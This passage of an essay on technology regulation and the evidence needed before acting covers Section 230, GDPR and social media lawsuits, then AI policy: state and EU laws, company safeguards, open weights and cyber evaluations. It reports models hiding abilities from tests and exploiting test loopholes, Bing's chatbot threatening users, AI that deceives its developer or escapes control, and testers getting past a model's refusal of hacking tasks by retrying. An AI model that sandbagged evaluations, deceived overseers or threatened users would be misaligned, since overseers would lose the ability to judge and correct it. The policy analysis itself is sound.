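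Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, a period that includes the start of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. They attribute the exit of about a third of the apps to the regulation and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users. The drop in new apps matters more in their model because nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so halving the number launched also removes some that would have become popular. They estimate that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

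This result has weaker controls than the advertising study. The regulation covered any app offered to Europeans, so most of the store was affected at once and there was no clean comparison group. Google was also purging low-quality apps and tightening its own rules in those years. The one-third loss also doesn't measure any privacy benefits of the regulation.

All three studies measure the business that rules prevent or permit, but not the harm they avoid. They also concern rules adopted after the internet was large. They make it likely that strict rules in the 1990s would have prevented some business, but they can't show that the internet needed rules as light as Section 230.

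### One exception and many failed bills

Congress added one exception to the text of Section 230 in the law's first thirty years. In 2018, after a long campaign against the classified advertising site Backpage, it passed FOSTA, which lets states prosecute websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking and lets victims sue them. The House passed it 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2. Craigslist, another classified site, closed its personal ads section within days of the Senate vote.

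Most of FOSTA's measured effects are side effects. In 2021 the GAO found that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once in three years, and that no victim had won damages under it. The FBI had seized Backpage five days before President Trump signed the law, using older criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked. Advertisers then moved to other sites, many of them abroad, which made investigations harder. In a 2020 survey of roughly 100 sex workers by the campaign group Hacking//Hustling, 72% reported less stable incomes after the law and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and self-selected, and the closure of Backpage would have caused some of these losses even without FOSTA.

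Broader bills failed. In 2021 Senator Mark Warner and two colleagues proposed to withdraw the protection from paid posts and to make companies prove that they qualified for it. A bill on child abuse images passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in 2020 but never reached the full Senate. The Kids Online Safety Act would have left Section 230 alone but required platforms to take care in designing features for minors. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it.

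One reason is that the critics want opposite things. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both called for repeal in 2020, Biden because he thought platforms removed too little and Trump because he thought they removed too much. Even a majority that opposes the present rule may therefore not agree on a replacement. Narrow laws still pass when the parties agree on them. In 2025, Congress gave platforms 48 hours after a complaint to take down intimate images posted without consent.

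Privacy law followed a similar course. In 2000 the FTC concluded from its survey of websites that self-regulation had failed, and it voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law. The next chairman dropped the request in 2001. The harm, or at least the shortfall, was visible within three years of Clinton's framework, but recognizing it did not lead to a remedy.

### Europe's second law

The EU had an easier task, since its 2000 directive already let victims sue a host that ignored a complaint. The Digital Services Act (2022) kept that rule and the ban on general monitoring, and added new duties. Platforms must explain why they remove a post. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for independent audits, give researchers data, and assess the risks their services create, including risks to children and elections. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide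 sales.

The EU took twenty years to propose the Digital Services Act, then adopted it in less than two. The Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against the social network X, in December 2025. That month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The law tightened regulation but left the original liability rule almost unchanged. It also relies on supervision rather than prior approval, so a company can still launch a feature first and assess it afterwards, unless it is a very large platform and the feature is likely to create serious risks.

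### Suing over design

Fixing harms once they appear also requires people to agree that they have appeared. In 2023 the US Surgeon General said there was not enough evidence to determine that social media was safe enough for children. The same year, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Both statements can be true, so the policy depends, as with titanium dioxide, on whether companies must prove safety or regulators must prove harm.

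With Congress deadlocked, American plaintiffs have looked for a way around Section 230. They sue over design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, not over what users posted. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately avoided suing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, as a publisher. By August 2026, about 2,400 such suits were in federal court and 3,300 were in a combined proceeding in California, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026).

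The trial judge in the federal cases had ruled that Section 230 blocked some claims about features, because choosing how to present posts is part of publishing them, but let others go ahead. Meta appealed immediately. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal without deciding which features the law protects. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company a right to avoid trial. Meta can still ask a judge to dismiss a case, but if the judge refuses, it must wait for a final judgment to appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls this result "absurd" and contrary to the law's text and purpose. The ruling will hurt small websites most, because the cost of a trial could ruin one that would eventually have won.

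In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled child sexual exploitation. It counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million, mostly for mental health services for young people. The combined $942 million is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion (Fortune, 2026).

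Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. It has since appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta's argument is stronger than it may sound, because nobody would get addicted to an endless feed of blank pages. A jury therefore has to separate the harm done by the scrolling from the harm done by the posts, and Section 230 protects Meta only from liability for the posts.

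On August 26, a week into another trial, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which needed a court's approval. Users under 18 would get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. that only a parent could lift. Meta would hide like counts from them and fund an independent auditor. It would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), or about 2% of its 2025 profit each year. If rival platforms accept similar protections, the daily limit would fall to one hour and Meta would pay $5 billion more. This condition presumably reflects the same fear of losing ground to rivals that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

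The settlement leaves the recommendation software on by default, and teenagers would have to turn autoplay off themselves. In ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, compares the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. He thinks the harm comes from what the feed delivers. His criticism is sensible, but it brings the dispute back to content, where Section 230 protects platforms most strongly.

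Most of the Los Angeles test cases have ended without verdicts. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with both teenagers in the second trial by late October. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled during jury selection in early November. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the states' deal does not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts. The largest sum so far came from a separate dispute in October, when a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about five months' profit, for misleading users about privacy and hate speech. Meta plans to appeal that order too.

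Courts have therefore started to do what advocates of a permissive start said they would, but late. Instagram opened in 2010, and the first verdict came more than 15 years later, when many of its first child users were adults. The verdicts depend on whether Section 230 covers design, which is still unsettled. If the appeals courts decide that it does, most of the pressure on the remaining defendants will disappear.

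### Why the early choices lasted

Companies built their businesses around Section 230, the 1996 rule. A platform that lets anyone post for free can't check everything, and it earns very little from each post. If, without Section 230, one post in ten million led to a lawsuit costing $100,000 to defend, the expected cost would be one cent per post. A platform that earned half a cent per post would have to close or screen most of its users. A stricter rule in 1996 would have shaped an industry that hardly existed, but now it would remove services that billions of people use daily, and legislators know they would be blamed.

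The Constitution is harder to change than any statute. Since Reno, the government has had to justify most limits on online speech to judges who start out suspicious of them, and in 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as generally protected expression. Some of the terms Meta accepted, such as hiding like counts, might not have survived a constitutional challenge if a state had written them into law. The doctrine can change, though. In 2025, 28 years after Reno, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to check visitors' ages, partly because the internet and age-checking tools had changed so much since the 1990s.

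Revision was quicker where Congress left the details to an agency. A 1998 law limits what websites may collect from children under 13, and in 2013 the FTC extended its rules under that law to tracking cookies and location data without a new act. The NIH could loosen its DNA guidelines for the same reason. No agency is in charge of Section 230, so only Congress or the courts can adjust it.

Lobbying explains part of the rest. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, a tiny fraction of its profits. But money does not explain everything, since the industry was small and poor when it won Section 230, and it lost badly on FOSTA. Technology companies opposed FOSTA until November 2017, when their main trade association accepted an amended version and Facebook endorsed it. Facebook could afford the moderators and lawyers that the new liability required, while Craigslist gave up its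 personal advertisements. The rules were easiest to tighten once the largest companies stopped objecting, and those companies had the least reason to object to rules that would hurt smaller rivals more.

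## How much evidence AI rules should wait for

Legislators had years to watch the internet's harms build up. They have less time with frontier AI, because companies often replace a model before anyone has finished studying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends neither course because its purpose is to summarise the science.

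### When waiting does not bring better evidence

Researchers know much more about some dangers of AI than others. They have solid data on AI's ability to find flaws in software, for example, but for dangers that might come from future AI systems they rely on modelling, laboratory experiments and theory. A government that acted only on solid data would address the dangers that have already appeared and ignore the less certain ones, even if those were much larger.

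The data also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio's team wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the strongest models were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

Waiting for more evidence may not help much if the tests are getting worse. Bengio's team found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the models the test would have caught recognise it and hide their abilities, the test catches only 40%, and that chance rises to about 6%. Officials who did not know about the hiding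 would still put the risk at 2%, about a third of its true level.

### What counts as enough evidence

Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the essay on resilience described earlier, and 16 other researchers wrote in 2024 that governments should adopt a "highly committal" policy only if the evidence for the risks behind it meets a high standard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study, and can also prevent them from collecting the evidence they say they need.

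Some of their reasons concern who produces the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from it. Technology companies also pay for much of the academic research on AI. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Several have since listed such ties. The complaint was fair, but it does not show that the proposed standard is wrong.

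Their other reason is that a good record can be misleading when failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%, so those flights were weak evidence of safety for the engineers who relied on them.

Tobacco companies called for more research for decades to delay regulation. Both sides of this dispute cite that history as a warning, and they agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Supporters of evidence-based policy want companies to test models with outside help before release, tell the public more about their safety practices, and report harms after release. They also want legal protection for independent researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus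 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, likewise calls on governments to set up reporting by frontier developers that would produce evidence.

Casper and colleagues explain the overlap by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, while process rules limit how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule immediately, because the process rule will reduce the ignorance. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including registering models, assessing risks inside the company and by outsiders, monitoring models after release, documenting how to shut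 them down, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents.

A legal duty to record possible dangers matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a possible defect can help the other side win a lawsuit, so a company may learn about a danger and keep no record of it.

Casper and colleagues say that process rules usually cost companies far less than substantive ones, and that leading developers had already promised to do the most expensive things on the list. They add that if legislators later go further because of the information, that is how evidence is supposed to affect policy. This argument is convincing for paperwork but less so for an outside risk assessment, which can delay a product as much as a substantive rule would if the company has to finish it before release. Reporting rules can also produce very little information, as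 the EPA found when it asked companies what they already knew about nanomaterials.

The two sides still disagree about substantive rules when the evidence stays inconclusive, partly because a "high evidentiary standard" can mean either good studies or a high probability of harm. The earlier example of a rule that costs 5 and would prevent a harm of 80 is worth having if the chance of harm is above 6.25%. If excellent studies put the chance at 30%, a government that required only good studies would adopt the rule. A government that required proof that harm was more likely than not would reject it, accepting an expected loss of 24 to save 5. It is sensible to demand good studies for costly rules, but demanding a high probability of harm is a mistake when the harm is much larger than the cost of preventing it.

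Supporters of evidence-based policy also want officials to look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. This stops governments from blaming AI for old problems, but the result depends on the baseline they choose. Suppose officials restrict a model only if it raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by more than one percentage point over what earlier models allowed. Ten releases could each add half a point, raising the chance by five points in total without any model exceeding the limit. Stefánsson's official, who ignored small increases in catastrophic risk, made the same mistake.

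### What American states make developers show

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He then sought advice from a panel of experts that Fei-Fei Li helped to lead. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires companies to disclose information but lets them decide whether to release a model.

The law's main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The company chooses its own danger thresholds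 and safeguards, but it must then follow the framework, and the state attorney general can sue if it does not.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company could be fined for breaking a promise to delay any model it cannot show to be safe, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures." A company can also weaken its framework, so long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publicity may still deter some companies from weakening their frameworks, and the law forbids them to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

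California's law handles marginal risk better. It disregards information that a model gives out if people could get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse its new model by arguing that a rival's model already gives the same help.

The duty to report critical safety incidents covers the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The state will therefore learn about many of the most serious failures only after somebody has been hurt, although reports of near misses would be more useful to officials who want to prevent harm. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, uses similar definitions but omits the condition about injury.

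SB 53 explicitly shifts the burden of proof in one place, lawsuits over retaliation. An employee who sues has to show only that reporting a danger probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. This makes it safer for employees to come forward, and they may be the only people who know that a company's published account is wrong.

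The RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 went beyond disclosure and would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. She signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Even the original ban would not have made companies prove that their models were safe, because the attorney general would have had to show in court that a risk was unreasonable.

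The amended text from the New York State Senate requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement to build or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts but not safety, although the requirement resembles a licence. New York's new oversight office matters more because it can write rules that require further reports, whereas California's technology department can only recommend changes to the definitions in its state's law.

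From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. It is an improvement, but the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework and kept good internal controls, so a company with a weak framework could pass every audit.

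The table compares the three state laws with the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Some in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 for the heavier duties |
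| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Routine outside check | None | None | Yearly audit | Commission can evaluate a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous | Company may release it | Company may release it | Company may release it | Company may release it, with the heavier duties |

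The laws of California and Illinois now meet about six of the 15 goals that Casper and colleagues set out, including basic information about models, internal risk assessments, security plans and whistleblower protection. They don't require companies to report regularly on how people use a model after its release, disclose how much computing power they have, or have a shutdown plan. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues credited the United States with fully meeting one goal, because it had a federal AI safety institute, and the EU with nine.

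The three state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere. This weakens the complaint that companies face conflicting rules, at least for catastrophic risk. The laws also share a gap, because none of them requires a company with little revenue to write a framework, however capable its model is. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

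### Europe's presumption of risk

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on the developer. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, meaning it could do large-scale harm across the EU. The company must notify the Commission and may present evidence that its model is an exception. If the company does not persuade the Commission, the model remains classified as a systemic risk. The company must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

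The presumption decides who must do this work, but it does not keep a model off the market. The Commission can tell a company to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and if necessary it can ask the company to withdraw the model. Doubt about a model's category therefore counts against the developer, but the Commission needs its own evidence before it demands a particular safeguard. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, divides the burden of proof in much the same way.

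A presumption based on computing power is crude, because some large models are harmless and some smaller ones may be harmful. Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for process rules, where a mistake means that a company does some unnecessary paperwork. They accept that a rule forbidding a model's release would need a careful comparison of costs and benefits. Until governments can evaluate models well themselves, computing power may be the only measure they can apply before training ends.

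The EU has reconsidered its timing, but mainly for other parts of the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products to August 2028. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a delay. The dates for the core duties on general-purpose models did not change, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they were already selling in August 2025. The delay was partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Setting a deadline before anyone knows how to meet it is acting too early in the sense that Bengio's team describes.

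### Federal control without a published standard

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order did not create that standard, because only Congress could replace the state laws with a national one.

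Another executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this was not a licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, described the result as a de facto licensing system.

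Federal policy was therefore looser than California's on paper, since California at least requires companies to publish their risk assessments. But it was stricter in practice, since no state law gives officials a comparable power to take a frontier model off the market because of what it can do. California's highest fine, $1 million, is 0.01% of sales for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and such a company would probably lose far more from 19 days without its best products.

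The larger difference is that nobody outside the government can tell how much evidence the federal system requires. A drug company knows it has to show safety and effectiveness, and the benzene case set how confident OSHA had to be. As of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. Officials have good reason to hide details that would help attackers, such as which weaknesses a model can exploit, but they could still publish the standard of proof and say who loses if the tests are inconclusive. Without that information, a company can't know which studies to pay for, and a court or legislator can't judge whether officials acted on too little evidence or too much.

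The episode supports an argument in "Radical Optionality" that an unprepared government may regulate badly when alarmed. It does not prove the argument, because officials may have had good secret evidence for the withdrawal.

### Safeguards for what a company cannot rule out

The strictest burden of proof in use before 2026 was one that some companies placed on themselves. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. When the company was about to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could give this help. But in one trial, people who used the model to plan how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for every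 earlier model but decided it could not do so for this one, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

Other developers made similar choices that year. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, without firm evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By November, three leading developers had applied enhanced safeguards, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

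Under a "cannot rule out" trigger, a company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability may still release its model, but only with filters, monitoring and better security. This can be a good compromise. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 50, that it would do a harm of 80 if it had the dangerous ability, and that safeguards cost 2 and prevent 90% of the harm. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model has the ability is above about 2.8% (2 divided by 72). Keeping the model off the market is never the best choice in this example, because release with safeguards would be worth 40 even if the danger were certain (50 minus 2 minus the remaining harm of 8).

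The answer changes if the possible harm is 8,000. The safeguards would then leave a harm of 800, and the company should hold the model back if the chance is above 6% (48 divided by 800). A company that cannot put the chance below 6% would have to stop, so the same doubt would be far more expensive. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was of this kind.

A company can also stretch the phrase "cannot rule out" when it decides what would rule a danger out. For another threshold, whether a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic has relied partly on a survey of its own staff. They know the work well, but they have a financial interest in the answer, and no outsider can repeat the test. The state laws don't solve this problem. A company that puts a "cannot rule out" trigger in its legal framework has to keep to it, but a rival may promise safeguards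 only for models that have demonstrably helped someone build a weapon.

### Bans on superintelligence

Some people think no safeguard would be good enough for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio signed the statement. Such a ban is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, because it would stay in place as long as experts disagreed.

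The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Prosecutors would need to show only that a system had a forbidden trait, not that it was dangerous or even probably dangerous.

This avoids the evidence dilemma during enforcement, but legislators would have to solve it when they wrote the list. If they included traits that appear long before any danger does, they would forbid useful systems. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. But a list limited to traits that appear only in very dangerous systems might reveal a model's danger too late. Karnofsky's safety margin raises the same difficulty for companies that set their own triggers,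 although a company can move its trigger in weeks and Congress may take years to change a law.

The strongest case for a ban is that nobody could learn by trial and error from a superintelligence that escaped human control. The potential loss is so large that superintelligence would fall in Kaivanto's stop band. This case depends on the loss being possible, which many researchers dispute, and on the ban covering the right systems. A ban would also limit what scientists could learn. If it covered only superintelligence, they could still study how to control weaker models, and their results might eventually produce the consensus that the 2025 statement calls for. A pause on all advanced development would limit them to ageing models, which might behave differently from the systems they were worried about.

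In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Most of the evidence about that danger is inside the companies, since they use their best models for their own research before they sell them. California and New York require large developers to send them regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both states keep the summaries confidential. From 2027 New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California's law explicitly allows the state to share incident reports with the federal government but does not mention sharing the summaries.

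## How far the four histories carry over to frontier AI

Companies hold most of the direct evidence about frontier AI, so people arguing for or against restricting it often draw on older technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. It concludes that such comparisons can help even when the technologies differ a great deal, because learning why an old policy would fail for AI is also useful. The table compares frontier AI with the four earlier cases on six features.

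| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Nanomaterials | Early internet | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Not if a dangerous organism spread | Not if a pandemic began | Sales can stop, but damaged lungs may not heal | Companies can change a feature, but not what it did to past users | Companies can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights |
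| How fast does evidence come, and from whom? | Weeks or months, from publicly funded scientists | Accident rates are still unknown | Years, mostly from companies that must test in order to sell | Years, from researchers and later from lawsuits | Days or weeks for tests of ability, mostly from the developers |
| Who must comply? | A handful of laboratories in 1975, thousands by the early 1980s | Fourteen laboratories for the riskiest flu work in 2017 | Makers and importers of hundreds of substances | Every website | A few leading developers, and anyone who copies open weights |
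| Can officials define the activity? | Yes, by technique | Only roughly | By size, but not always by form | Hardly | By rough measures such as computing power |
| What does delay cost? | Some medical research | Little for the ferret studies, more for tuberculosis | Some products | Probably a good deal of new business | Useful tools, and ground lost to rivals |
| Are the rules easy to change? | Yes, because a funding agency wrote them | Replacements came late | Slowly | Section 230 has hardly changed in 30 years | Orders take days, statutes take years |

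### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, or add a filter when somebody finds a new way to misuse it, but publishing the weights permanently removes these options, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users may not need to remove a published model's safeguards to misuse it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

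Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date when a publicly sold closed model first reached its score. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider for hacking ability. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October.

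AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. Governments have the same few months, which would be enough for the prepared government in the earlier example but not for the unprepared one. Even the NIH would barely have kept up, though at its quickest it revised its DNA guidelines about every three months.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) uses American controls on encryption to argue that policymakers should be wary of any rule that depends on controlling software or model weights. For about two decades the government classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined users abroad got them anyway, and the weakened versions that companies built for export left security holes that experts were still finding in 2023.

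That is good advice about weights already in circulation. But while a good mathematician could reinvent an encryption method, only the developer has a copy of a frontier model before publication, and few others could afford to train an equal. Officials who want any control over open weights therefore have to act before release.

People can lose little from such a delay, because they can use the hosted version in the meantime. Suppose publishing the weights would add a benefit of 10 a year to what the hosted model provides, but carry a 5% chance of a net harm of 100. If three months of outside testing would catch 80% of dangerous models, waiting would prevent an expected harm of 4 and give up a benefit of about 2.5. But if a rival published an equally dangerous model during those three months, waiting might prevent no harm.

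### Tests that go out of date

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that it needed harder tests.

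The hardest cyber test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The network follows many of the usual recommendations for cyber defence, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, though the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, in a median time of about 15 hours and at a median cost of $168. AISI had switched the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do to a well-defended company. But AISI's chief executive had expected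 the test to last a lot longer, and the models solved it the first time they tried.

AISI's forecasts also went out of date quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate means slightly less than threefold growth in a year, and the second means nearly sixfold.

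AISI depends on developers for access to their models, whereas the biologists who tested recombinant DNA could buy mice without anyone's permission. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November and published the results about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could end it.

### Forecasts more than a hundredfold apart

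In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and a safeguard costing 10 would halve the chance of it happening. The safeguard is worth having if the chance without it is above 2%. It prevents an expected loss of only 0.6 by the sceptics' estimate, and 100 by the worried group's.

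A larger survey does not settle the matter. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Someone who accepted those figures would be indifferent to the safeguard if progress were slow and strongly in favour of it if progress were rapid, so she would still have to forecast the pace.

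The sceptics in the 2023 exercise were mostly superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, acknowledges that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters do, and that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. These are reasons to discount the higher figures somewhat. But superforecasters built their records on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a track record in estimating the odds that civilisation will end.

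The two groups agree much more about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. They mainly disagree about how far a disaster could spread before people stopped it.

Experts on gain-of-function research disagreed by far more, but laboratories could have recorded some of the data those experts lacked, namely the accident rate. No one can collect failure data on an AI system that hasn't been built.

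### The lesson people take from each case

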